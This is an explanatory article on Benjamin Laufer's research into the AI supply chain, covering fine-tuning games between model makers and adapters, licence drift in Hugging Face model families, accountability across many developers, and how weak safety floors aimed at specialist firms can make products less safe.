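# Benjamin Laufer on fine-tuning games and accountability across the AI supply chain

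## Who is Benjamin Laufer, and what does an AI supply chain look like?

Benjamin Laufer studies how a series of firms and developers, each building on the previous one's work, produce an AI product, and how rules change what each of them does. He graduated from Princeton University in 2019 with a degree in operations research and financial engineering, and wrote his senior thesis on how earlier decisions in the criminal courts affect later ones. He spent two years as a data scientist at Lime, which rents out electric scooters and bicycles, before starting a doctorate in information science in 2021 at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. His 2026 curriculum vitae names two advisers there: Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist who works on networks, and Helen Nissenbaum, who writes on the ethics of technology. His papers roughly reflect those two fields, as some use mathematical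 models and large datasets and others are essays on responsibility. He has since completed the PhD, and Microsoft lists him as a Senior Applied Scientist.

### One product, several makers

In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an opinion article in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer describes a company that makes software to summarize physicians' clinical notes. Such a company would probably start with a general-purpose model, one built to be adapted to many uses, such as GPT or Claude, rather than train its own from scratch. It would then fine-tune that model, which means training it further or otherwise adapting it for the clinic. The AI supply chain is the sequence of parties that build, adapt, package and sell a product like this one.

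Safety work is spread along the chain too. The maker of the general-purpose model decides how to train it, how to evaluate it in general, which safeguards to add and what to document. The software company decides how to validate the summaries clinically, when a human should review them and how to monitor errors. Neither can easily do the other's share, because the model's maker cannot foresee every clinical use and the software company has trouble spotting weaknesses that came with the model.

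Laufer wrote *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) with Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, who works on ethics and computation at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper reduces the supply chain to two players. The generalist moves first and makes the general-purpose model. The specialist then adapts it to one domain, such as clinical notes. The two divide the revenue.

Two terms from game theory recur in this work, and a small example with invented numbers explains both. Suppose two firms split a product's revenue equally, and each can do thorough safety work at a cost of 3 or light work at a cost of 1. The product earns 10 if both are thorough, 7 if only one is, and 4 if neither is.

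| Generalist's work | Specialist's work | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Thorough | 2 | 2 |
| Thorough | Light | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Light | Thorough | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Light | Light | 1 | 1 |

The specialist moves last, and it earns more from light work whatever the generalist has done. If the generalist has been thorough, the specialist earns 2.5 from light work and 2 from thorough work. If the generalist has been light, those figures are 1 and 0.5. The generalist can foresee that the specialist will do light work, so it expects to earn 0.5 from thorough work and 1 from light work, and it does light work as well. This outcome is the game's equilibrium. We find it by working backwards from the last mover, with each party doing what is best for itself at its turn.

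Both firms would earn more if both were thorough, so the equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal. An agreement is Pareto-optimal when no change to it can help one party without hurting another, as is the case for a deal in which both firms do thorough work. The firms don't reach that outcome because the specialist would gain by breaking the deal once the generalist had done its part. In Laufer's games, the firms choose how much to invest instead of picking between two fixed options, but we can reason backwards in the same way to solve them.

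### Family trees on Hugging Face

Real supply chains have more than two links, and researchers can observe part of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models for others to download and modify. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) gathered the records of all 1.86 million models on the site at the time.

They first collected each model's metadata, a short structured record with its name, task, creation date, number of downloads and tags. Some tags give the licence or the languages, and others name the existing model the developer started from. In a second pass, they fetched the model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses, performance and risks. About 67% of the models had one.

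Laufer and his co-authors rebuilt model family trees by linking each model to the parent named in its tags. Each tree contains a base model and all the models derived from it, directly or through other models. A model can be derived from another in several ways. A fine-tune is a version of the model that has been trained further. A quantization is a copy that stores the model's numbers at lower precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to the original, and a merge combines two or more models into one.

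IBM's language model Granite 3.1 heads a tree of 147 models that spans five generations. It has 18 direct children, of which 13 are quantizations and five are fine-tunes. Only two of those children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Some trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep, but in many, most of the models are only a step or two from one popular model. A company that builds clinical software from an open model may therefore be adapting the work of several earlier developers, some of whom it has never heard of.

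### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues next asked whether related models in these trees resemble each other the way relatives in a species do. They treated the models' metadata as a stand-in for DNA and measured how much of it two models share.

The calculation starts from a list of the words and word pairs that appear most often across all the records. Each model gets a row of numbers, one for each term. Each number is the term's count in the model's record divided by the fraction of all records that contain the term, so rare terms weigh more than common ones. The similarity between two models with rows *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between the rows, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖). It equals 1 when two records use the terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Five other measures, including some that compare model cards or count character-by-character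 edits, gave broadly similar results.

For this part, the researchers kept only fine-tuning links, which gave them 191,072 parent–child pairs and about 119.8 million sibling pairs (two models fine-tuned from the same parent). Sibling pairs are so numerous because every two children of a parent form a pair, so a parent with 500 children accounts for 124,750 of them. The researchers therefore estimated the averages from samples.

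As expected, members of a family were much more alike than models paired at random. Surprisingly, siblings were, on average, more similar to each other than to their parent, the reverse of what simple inheritance with random copying errors would produce. If every child copied its parent and changed one trait in ten at random, a child would match its parent on 90% of traits, but two siblings would match on only about 81%, since either of them could have changed. For siblings to be more alike, the children of a model must tend to change in the same direction. In one of the four-model family shapes that the researchers examined, however, a parent and child were more alike than a pair of siblings.

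It is less clear how much this reveals about the models themselves, because the comparison is between their records. Two developers who use the same training software may end up with the same tags without having made the same choices. The creation date adds a smaller distortion, because Hugging Face began recording it in March 2022 and gave every older model that date, which could make those models look more alike than they are.

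### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and his co-authors looked at one trait at a time to find the direction of change. They call a difference between parent and child a mutation. Its size is the fraction of the two models' distinct values that they don't share. If a parent lists English, French, German and Chinese and its child lists only English, they share one language out of four, so the mutation is 0.75. A model has only one licence, so a licence mutation is either 0 or 1. The mutation rate is the average over all parent-child links.

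Licences changed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent–child links. These links outnumber the fine-tuning links, so they must include other kinds of derivative as well. The changes ran mostly in one direction. Among the 20 most common licences, 140 pairs had one licence turning into the other more often than the reverse, and the researchers found a single ordering of the 20 that fits 132 of those pairs (94%). The same ordering accounts for 84% of individual changes. Because they chose the ordering to fit the data, it would have fitted somewhat more than half of the pairs even if the changes had been random, but 94% is far above that.

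The ordering starts with licences that impose conditions, such as those for Google's Gemma models and most of those for Meta's Llama models. Permissive and copyleft licences come towards the end. Permissive licences allow almost any use, while copyleft licences require anyone who passes on a modified version to keep the same terms. There are exceptions to this pattern. The very permissive MIT licence is ninth, ahead of the licence for Llama 3.3, and one licence that forbids commercial use is fourteenth.

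Anyone who passes on Gemma or a model derived from it must include a copy of the Gemma licence, which prohibits certain uses, including sexually explicit content. Yet when a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model carries a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts how people may use the model.

Laufer and colleagues infer that developers feel more pressure towards openness than fear of legal enforcement. However, the data would look the same whether a developer knowingly dropped the original terms or accepted a default setting without thinking. It is also unclear how many of these changes break the law. The abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 conference listing of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes the drift as "often in violation" of the original licence's terms, while the longer preprint refers only to possible violations and does not count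 them.

Base models with large families also tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a handful, usually including English. Of the models that list any language, over 75% list English and 4.4% list Chinese. The number of Chinese-made models on the site was growing, but the researchers saw no comparable drift towards Chinese.

Documentation gets thinner down the supply chain. Where parent and child models both have a model card, the parent's is about twice as long on average, a difference of around 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or a close variant. The averages may be skewed by a few enormous cards (the longest runs to 18 million characters) and by parents with many children, which are counted many times. Someone who publishes a quantized copy may also have little to add to the original card,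 so a short card isn't proof of careless work. Still, a firm that adopts a model several generations down will often find less written about it than the first developer provided.

### What the records leave out

The trees are only as accurate as the parent labels on Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues counted a relationship only if someone had recorded it there, so a fine-tune with no parent tag looks like an unrelated model. They did not check the labels against the models' weights, which might have exposed errors. Different sizes of the same model also count as separate families. For example, the versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters each head their own tree. The records may have large gaps. *LLM DNA*, a 2026 paper by another group that tries to infer descent from how models behave, starts by observing that relationships between models are often undocumented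 or unclear.

The researchers left merged models out of the similarity results because a model with two parents does not fit in a tree. When they measured the shape of whole families, they included merged models but counted only the first parent listed for each. Merges were still rare in the snapshot. If they become common, most of the site could turn into one connected web, and dividing models into separate families would be much less useful.

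The larger gap for the questions in Laufer's games is the information Hugging Face doesn't record. The data cover no closed models, such as GPT or Claude, which his clinical-notes company would most likely use. They also leave out revenue, contracts between firms, and spending on safety. The study shows that long chains exist and that written terms and documentation tend to thin out along them, but without the missing data it cannot test whether one firm does less safety work because it expects another to do more.

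It has apparently not yet appeared in a journal. In March 2026, Laufer's website still listed it as a revision at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

### The problem of many hands

If the clinical software leaves a drug allergy out of a summary and a patient is harmed, someone should answer for it, but the longer the chain, the harder it is to work out who. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem three years before the Hugging Face study. It builds on a 1996 paper in which Nissenbaum, who also co-authored the 2022 paper, described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers.

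They combine two ideas of accountability. In the first, from moral philosophy, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. In the second, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, accountability is a relationship in which one party owes explanations to a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or the people harmed, and the forum can judge and sometimes punish that party. Any working arrangement then has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

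The barrier that bears most directly on the supply chain is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, those whose work most directly caused a harm may not have made the important decisions. Nissenbaum had in mind large software teams, and programs that depend on other programs and on hardware. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this worse because different people may define the task, choose the data, train the model, select the best version and monitor it in use. A bias that enters with the data can grow at a later stage. A general-purpose model adds another layer, since many people have already contributed to the model before a specialist builds on it. If the model's maker never specified what it was suitable for, the maker may be partly to blame. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

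The other three barriers let people avoid answering for harm even when the chain is short. Developers can blame a harm on a "bug", as if errors were unavoidable. They can also make the computer a scapegoat. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer-detection system that is 94% accurate, as its makers promised. When it misses a tumour, the makers can say that it performed as specified, although people decided that a 6% error rate was acceptable. The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies claim strong property rights over their software and data while disclaiming responsibility for harm in their terms of service.

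Several of the remedies aim to make each link in the chain visible. Cooper and colleagues want standards of care for reusing pre-trained models, and audits at every stage of development instead of a single check at the end. They also want licence writers to consider the problem of many hands when they set the terms for using a model. Licence drift can undermine that last remedy, which depends on each developer passing the terms on. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Gemma model and publishes it under the MIT licence, without the original agreement. A firm that builds on the new version sees only the MIT terms, though the original restrictions may still legally bind it. The next developer down the chain has even less chance of finding out about them.

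Strict liability requires a party to compensate victims even if nobody can show that it was at fault, so it does not depend on that kind of record-keeping. Cooper and colleagues suggest it for harms to which many parties contributed, and would place it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, so that victims no longer bear the losses from bad luck. For clinical software, it is hard to decide who that is, because the specialist understands the clinic and the generalist understands the model. Holding the company closest to the patient responsible is the obvious choice, but it carries a risk. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a later game-theoretic paper, Laufer, Heidari and Kleinberg found that a weak safety rule aimed mainly at specialists can leave the final product less safe than no rule at all.

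## How do a model's maker and the firms that adapt it share revenue and effort?

The backfiring result builds on an earlier game that has no safety rule. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer and colleagues let a generalist and a specialist decide how to split the revenue from a product and how much to spend on improving the product. They measure its quality with a single number, called performance. They assume revenue equals performance unless they say otherwise, so a product with a performance of 25 earns 25.

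### The order of play

A generalist firm builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm fine-tunes it. They first bargain over δ, the fraction of revenue that goes to the generalist. The generalist then builds the model to performance α₀, the specialist raises its performance to α₁, and they split the revenue as agreed. In the paper's example, they settle on δ = 0.8, the generalist brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. The generalist receives 20 in revenue and the specialist receives 5. If they can't agree on a share, there is no product and both earn nothing.

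Each firm's profit, which the paper calls its utility, is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work:

Generalist: U_G = δ·r(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)

Specialist: U_D = (1 − δ)·r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀)

Here r is the revenue, φ₀ is the cost of building the model, and φ₁ is the cost of raising its performance from α₀ to α₁.

The firms fix the revenue split δ before either spends anything and never renegotiate it, which protects the generalist. If they could renegotiate once the model existed, the specialist could threaten to walk away unless it got a larger share, since the generalist would already have paid for its work. A generalist that expected this would invest less. Economists call this the hold-up problem, which Laufer and colleagues mention as related work but leave out of their game.

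### Solving the game

To get exact answers, Laufer and colleagues assume that each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution. The generalist pays c₀α₀² and the specialist pays c₁(α₁ − α₀)², so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost.

We solve the game backwards, starting with the specialist. One more unit of performance brings it 1 − δ in revenue and costs it 2c₁(α₁ − α₀). It keeps improving the model until the two are equal, which gives

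α₁ = α₀ + (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

The generalist can foresee this. The specialist will add the same amount whatever α₀ is, so the generalist only has to compare its own gain from another unit, δ, with the cost, 2c₀α₀. It chooses

α₀ = δ/(2c₀).

The specialist's addition doesn't depend on α₀ because the specialist's cost depends only on how much it improves the model, not on how good the model was to begin with. This is a strong assumption, since a specialist might find a capable model much easier to adapt, or might find little left to improve.

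Suppose that c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 2, so that any given improvement costs the specialist twice as much as the generalist. Then α₀ = δ/2 and α₁ = (1 + δ)/4. The generalist earns δ/4 and the specialist earns (1 − δ)(1 + 3δ)/8.

### Why a firm gains by giving revenue away

If a specialist free to dictate terms keeps all the revenue (δ = 0), the generalist has no reason to build anything, and the specialist has to do all the work itself. The specialist then reaches a performance of 0.25, spends 0.125 and makes a profit of 0.125.

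If the specialist instead gives up a third of the revenue, the generalist builds a model with performance 0.167. The specialist adds another 0.167, for a total of 0.333. The specialist's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.222, but its costs fall from 0.125 to 0.056, so its profit rises to 0.167. It gains because the generalist now does half of the work, and at a lower cost. If the specialist gives up more than a third, the product keeps improving, but the specialist loses more revenue than the improvement is worth to it.

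The generalist has no such reason to share in this example, since its profit keeps rising until δ = 1. With the costs reversed (c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 1), a generalist that could set the split alone would keep only two thirds of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets other companies build iPhone apps and shares the revenue with them because the apps make the phone more attractive.

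Performance is highest at δ = 1, where the generalist receives all the revenue and α₁ reaches 0.5. The specialist then earns nothing and doesn't improve the model. This result is specific to quadratic costs. If costs rose with the cube of each firm's contribution, and c₀ and c₁ stayed the same, performance would peak at δ = 2/3.

Joint profit also peaks at δ = 2/3 in the quadratic example, at 0.292. A single company that owned both firms and chose both investments would make 0.375, by building a model with a performance of 0.5 and improving it to 0.75. Separate firms invest less because each pays the full cost of its own work but keeps only part of the revenue.

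### Which deal should they choose?

Both firms gain from raising δ, the generalist's share of revenue, until it reaches 1/3. Any further increase helps the generalist and hurts the specialist. The Pareto-optimal deals therefore run from 1/3 to 1, although at 1 the specialist earns no more than it would by walking away.

Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that as δ increases, each firm's profit only rises, only falls, or rises to a single peak and then falls. The Pareto-optimal deals are then those between the two firms' preferred values of δ that earn both firms more than having no deal. If no such deal exists, the best they can do is not make one. The researchers show that this condition on profits holds when costs rise with the square or any higher power of a firm's contribution. Their simulations found exceptions for lower powers.

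That leaves a wide range of possible deals, and economists have proposed several rules for choosing among them, known as bargaining solutions. Laufer and colleagues compare four:

- The joint-profit solution maximizes the sum of the two profits. The paper calls it the "vertical monopoly" solution, because a single owner of both firms would want the same thing.
- The egalitarian solution makes the profit of the worse-off firm as large as possible.
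- The Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximizes the two profits multiplied together.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each firm the same fraction of the most it could earn in any Pareto-optimal deal.

With c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 2, they come out as follows, alongside three other values of δ for comparison.

| Deal | δ | Final performance | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
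|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist keeps all revenue | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Best for the specialist | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Egalitarian | 0.577 | 0.394 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Nash | 0.623 | 0.406 | 0.156 | 0.135 |
| Joint profit | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.699 | 0.425 | 0.175 | 0.117 |
| Best for the generalist | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |

The four solutions produce almost the same joint profit here, so they differ mainly in how they divide it. They differ more when one firm's costs are much higher than the other's. The joint-profit solution then gives nearly all the revenue to the firm with lower costs, while the other three still split it between both firms. Under the egalitarian solution, the specialist gets at least a third of the revenue however high its costs are, because it can refuse the deal and there is no product without it.

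Laufer and colleagues call these solutions "normative prescriptions", or proposals for how firms ought to divide their gains. Each rests on a view of what makes a division good, such as the largest total or the best result for whoever gets least. The game doesn't make the firms adopt any of them. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) add that real firms may reach deals that break the rules behind all of these solutions, especially when they reason imperfectly. Researchers would need the terms of actual contracts to find out which solution is closest to practice.

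The solutions also depend on both firms knowing each other's costs, which Laufer and colleagues assume are public. A specialist has a reason to misstate its own costs. Suppose the firms agree on the egalitarian solution, and the specialist claims its costs are as low as the generalist's. The solution then sets δ at 0.5 instead of 0.577. The specialist's profit rises from 0.144 to 0.156, while the generalist's falls from 0.144 to 0.125. The generalist would find out only when the finished product turned out worse than promised.

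### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

A general-purpose model usually serves many domains, so Laufer and colleagues also solve the game with any number of specialists. The generalist builds one model and collects a share of the revenue from each domain. It can negotiate a separate revenue split δ with each specialist or set the same one for all, as an app store might. If one specialist refuses a deal, the others can still go ahead.

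Every specialist benefits from what the others pay. If ten specialists like the one in the example each gave up a third of their revenue, the generalist would build a model ten times as good, and each specialist's profit would rise from 0.167 to 1.17. But once the other specialists' shares added up to half or more, the remaining one would prefer to pay nothing and use the model the others had funded. A real generalist would probably refuse to supply it on those terms.

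Specialists also differ in how much work they do. A contributor improves the model before selling it, a free-rider sells it unchanged, and an abstainer doesn't use it at all. A free-rider still hands over the agreed share of its revenue. Laufer and colleagues sort specialists into these types with two tests, both applied before the specialist has improved anything.

One test is whether the specialist's share of revenue from the unchanged model exceeds the cost of adopting it: (1 − δᵢ)·rᵢ(α₀) > φᵢ(α₀; α₀). The other is whether a small improvement would add more to the specialist's revenue than to its costs: (1 − δᵢ)·rᵢ′(α₀) > φᵢ′(α₀; α₀), where the primes mark rates of change as performance rises.

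As an invented example, suppose the model's performance is 10 and each specialist keeps half of its revenue. Each specialist then receives 5 from selling the model unchanged and 0.5 for every additional unit of performance.

| Product | Cost of adopting the model | Cost of the next unit of performance | Specialist's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-notes software | 2 | 0.2 | Contributor |
| Rebranded writing assistant | 1 | 0.8 | Free-rider |
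| Chatbot that needs its own secure servers | 8 | 0.8 | Abstainer |
| Diagnostic tool that needs official approval | 8 | 0.2 | Contributor or abstainer |

The tests don't show whether the firm with the diagnostic tool will contribute, so it has to look at the whole cost curve. The tool would lose 3 if sold unchanged, but each early unit of improvement recovers 0.3. If the cost of improvement stays at 0.2 per unit for more than ten units, the firm can make a profit and will contribute. If the cost jumps above 0.5 after five units, the firm can recover only 1.5, so it will abstain.

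A firm can apply both tests with very little information, but they are valid only if the specialist's profit has a single peak as performance increases. Suppose hospitals will pay no more for a better product until its accuracy passes some threshold. Small improvements would then lose money, and the firm would count as a free-rider under both tests, even if a large investment would be very profitable.

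### Fees, free models and competitors

Many specialists pay for a model by use and don't share revenue. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) describe a common arrangement in which the specialist pays a fine-tuning fee based on how much data it uses to train the model, and later an inference fee based on how much it uses the fine-tuned model. Their examples are Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data to build assistants for lawyers.

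A usage fee can work much like a revenue share. If each use of a product earns the specialist 5 and costs it 2.5 in fees, the generalist receives half of the revenue, as it would at δ = 0.5. The fee is less like a revenue share if the specialist sells flat-rate subscriptions, because its heaviest users then cost it more without paying more. A fine-tuning fee has no counterpart in Laufer's game, because it makes the specialist's own improvements more expensive.

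Qian and colleagues also have two specialists compete for the same customers, whereas in Laufer's game each specialist has a domain to itself. In their model, policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices leave the specialists with less to gain from fine-tuning, so they may do less of it and offer worse products. Policies that strengthen competition over quality always help consumers, but they reduce the specialists' profits and raise the generalist's.

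Other generalists release their models' weights for free. They then have no payment to bargain over, so δ no longer explains why they would invest. Qiu and colleagues instead assume that openness improves the generalist's reputation. They score openness, ω, from 0 to 1, and replace the generalist's revenue with (εω + δ(1 − ω))·r(α₁), where ε is the strength of the reputational benefit. If the model is fully open (ω = 1), the generalist gets only that benefit, and the specialist keeps all the revenue but has to pay to run the model. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* adds a longer-term motive. Openness may help the developer improve its next model and so attract more demand for it, though it can also help the developer's rivals.

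In a 2024 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), specialists enter a market one after another. According to Qiu and colleagues, moderate openness leads early specialists to fine-tune less so that they can outcompete later ones. The weaker products leave the generalist, the specialists and consumers worse off than if the model were closed.

The November 2026 revision has one specialist and two competing generalists. The established generalist sets a fee for each use and decides how much technical information to publish. The specialist adapts the established generalist's model, and in the next period the rival offers its own model at a low fee. Experience with the established model lowers the specialist's cost of adapting it further, but the published information also lowers the cost of adapting the rival's model. The specialist stays with the established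 model if its experience saves it at least as much as the published information would save it on the rival's model.

We can calculate what this means for the fee using values from one of the paper's illustrations and a learning strength of 0.25. Each unit of use earns the specialist 5, and the established generalist can initially charge either 2.5 or 0.5 for it. If the generalist charges 2.5 and publishes everything, it loses the specialist and earns 7.8 in total. If it publishes less at the same fee, it keeps the specialist and earns 8.6. If it charges 0.5, it earns 9.0, because the specialist uses the model much more, gains experience and stays. In Laufer's game, a firm gives up revenue so that its partner will work harder. Here the generalist also does so to stop its partner from leaving. But to keep their model manageable, Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the generalists' models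 fixed, which leaves out the investment decision at the centre of Laufer's game.

### Who pays for harm?

The basic game includes only the two firms' profits. If clinical software leaves out a patient's allergy, the resulting injury doesn't affect either firm's profit unless it reduces revenue. In the conference version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues suggest that performance can stand in for the total benefit the firms offer society. That works only when a better-performing product doesn't also do more damage. They acknowledge that a full measure of social benefit would have to account for consumers and others affected by the product, as well as its makers.

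The game also does not assign legal liability. It describes how firms share profit and effort, and a generalist that takes two thirds of the revenue might still owe an injured patient nothing under its contracts. Laufer and colleagues presented the game, for a workshop talk that Kleinberg gave in 2023, as a way to understand the incentives behind questions of responsibility and regulation. Its single measure of quality limits its use for these questions, because a product can perform well and still be dangerous. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* therefore treats safety as a separate attribute, and each firm must decide how much to invest in it.

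## When does a safety rule make AI products less safe?

Laufer, Heidari and Kleinberg add a regulator to the game. Before either firm invests, the regulator announces a safety floor (θ), a legal minimum level of safety. A floor for the generalist (θ_G) applies to the general-purpose model, and a floor for the specialist (θ_D) applies to the finished product. Safety here means any work that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filtering a model's outputs. A floor backfires if the finished product is less safe than it would have been with no rule.

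*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* appeared as a preprint in March 2025. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the final version on 20 July 2026.

### A floor for the specialist alone

The preprint starts with a simple game in which the firms invest only in safety. The generalist brings safety to β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r·β₁. The profits have the same form as before:

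Generalist: U_G = δ·r·β₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: U_D = (1 − δ)·r·β₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose c₀ = c₁ = r = 1 and the firms split the revenue equally (δ = 1/2). With no rule, the generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist then raises it to 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.4, which is below the level the firms already reach. The generalist can now stop investing, because the specialist must reach 0.4 by itself or leave the market. The specialist complies because it receives 0.2 and spends 0.16, so it earns 0.04. The generalist's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it no longer spends anything, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2 while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

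A generalist that invests nothing earns half of the floor, which is more than 0.1875 only if the floor is above 0.375. Lower floors change nothing. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, by up to about a quarter when the floor is just above 0.375. A floor of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as before.

| Floor | Generalist's investment | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
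|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.3 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 on the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 on the specialist | 0.168 | 0.8 | 0.372 | 0 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the generalist | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on the generalist and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A high safety floor that applies only to the specialist raises safety but eliminates the specialist's profit. The generalist invests just enough to keep the specialist from quitting and keeps the rest of the gain. If the floor is above 2, the two firms can't both break even however they divide the work, so they don't make the product.

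A floor on the generalist alone never makes the product less safe. In the example, it has no effect up to 0.25. Above that, the generalist has to build a safer model, and the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. But a floor above about 0.68 would make the generalist lose money and abandon the product.

The range of floors that backfire also depends on how the firms share revenue. Floors on the specialist backfire between 0.45 and 0.5 if the generalist receives 20% of revenue, and between about 0.30 and 0.5 if it receives 80%. A generalist with a larger share invests more when there is no rule, so it has more spending to cut.

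### Why some weak floor always backfires

Theorem 3.1 in the preprint generalizes the example. Suppose costs are quadratic, buyers pay something for safety, and each firm receives some of the revenue (0 < δ < 1). Then there is always a safety floor, lower than the level the product would reach without regulation, that makes the product less safe when the regulator applies it only to the specialist.

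The proof starts from the fact that, under a weak floor, the firms can still do what they did before. The generalist has no reason to switch to an outcome in which the specialist exceeds the floor, because that outcome was also possible without the rule and the generalist liked its original choice at least as much. It will therefore change its plans only if it gains from an outcome in which the specialist exactly meets the floor. In that case, it should invest as little as it can without driving the specialist out, which is θ_D − √((1 − δ)rθ_D/c₁), or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

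A safety floor can make it profitable for the generalist to invest less, and the proof in the June 2025 revision suggests a simple way to see why. Suppose the floor in our example is 0.49, and the generalist cuts its investment from 0.25 to 0.23. Without the floor, the specialist would bring safety to 0.48, but the law makes it go to 0.49. The generalist has cut its investment by 0.02, while the product has lost only 0.01 of safety. At 0.25, the last bit of safety cost the generalist as much as it brought in. Now the generalist avoids the cost of two units of safety and loses the revenue from only one, so its profit rises. It saves 0.0096 in costs and loses 0.005 in revenue. Investing nothing raises its profit further, to 0.245.

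Laufer and his co-authors expect almost the same proof to work when costs rise with a higher power of each firm's contribution.

### Making promises binding

The last row of the table shows the opposite result. With floors of 0.5 on the generalist and 1 on the specialist, each firm contributes 0.5. Safety doubles from 0.5 to 1, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Firms can gain from a rule that only takes options away. Without the rule, they face the same problem as the firms that chose between thorough and light work. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it had promised, but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The two floors make both promises binding, which economists call a commitment device.

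Theorem 3.2 generalizes the result. Starting from the unregulated outcome, the regulator sets the generalist's floor ε above its current investment and the specialist's floor 2ε above the current final safety level. Each firm pays for ε of extra safety but shares the revenue from 2ε. For a small enough ε, both firms gain, whatever their shares of the revenue.

The preprint suggests that this may help explain why some companies publicly ask for regulation, a point the PNAS version leaves out. But the generalist in the example would rather have a floor of 1 on the specialist alone, because safety would be the same and the generalist would earn 0.414 instead of 0.25. A model maker that asks for regulation may therefore be asking for rules that apply to its customers.

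### Adding performance

In the full game, firms invest in both performance and safety. Each firm's cost includes a cross-term, c_αβ, for how the two interact. If c_αβ is negative, working on both together is cheaper than working on each separately, while a positive value means that work on one makes the other more expensive.

In March 2025, Laufer and colleagues had proved their general results only for the safety-only game and used simulations for the rest. The June revision added a proof for the full game with quadratic costs. Some floor on the specialist backfires whenever both firms' cross-terms satisfy

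c_αβ < min(√(c_αα·c_ββ), c_αα·r_β/r_α, c_ββ·r_α/r_β).

Here c_αα and c_ββ are a firm's costs for performance and safety, and r_α and r_β are what buyers pay for each. The condition ensures the firms would invest in both even without a rule. If all the other numbers are 1, the cross-term must be below 1.

The theorem seems to contain a slip, which is also in the PNAS text. It places the floor that backfires just below the generalist's unregulated investment, while the June proof places it just below the product's final safety. In the worked example, a floor just below 0.25 would have no effect.

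The result that both firms can gain also requires that the cross-term not be too far below zero. If safety and performance strongly support each other, the market may already encourage both, and small increases in the two floors may not raise profits.

For the main simulations, Laufer and colleagues set the cross-terms to zero and every other cost and revenue number to 1. They solved the game for every combination of 507 pairs of floors and 98 revenue splits, or 49,686 games in all. They then let the firms bargain over the split after learning the rule, under the joint-profit, Nash or egalitarian solution. At least one pair of floors still backfired under each solution. Joint profit was highest with floors of 0.5 on the generalist and 1 on the specialist, as in the last row of the table.

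The PNAS version is more cautious than the preprint about the size of the effect. It describes the floors that backfired in these simulations as a narrow set with "modest safety impacts", and reports that a wider set of floors helped both firms. It also presents the theorems as existence results, which show that an outcome is possible but not how common it is in real markets.

With an equal revenue split, a safety floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 still makes the product less safe. The specialist keeps some profit until the floor reaches 0.75, because it also earns money from performance.

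When the researchers varied the cross-terms in the preprint, the firms sometimes divided the work. When only the specialist had a safety floor, the generalist worked only on performance and left safety to the specialist. When only the generalist had one and the cross-term was high, they swapped roles.

### Laufer's advice to regulators

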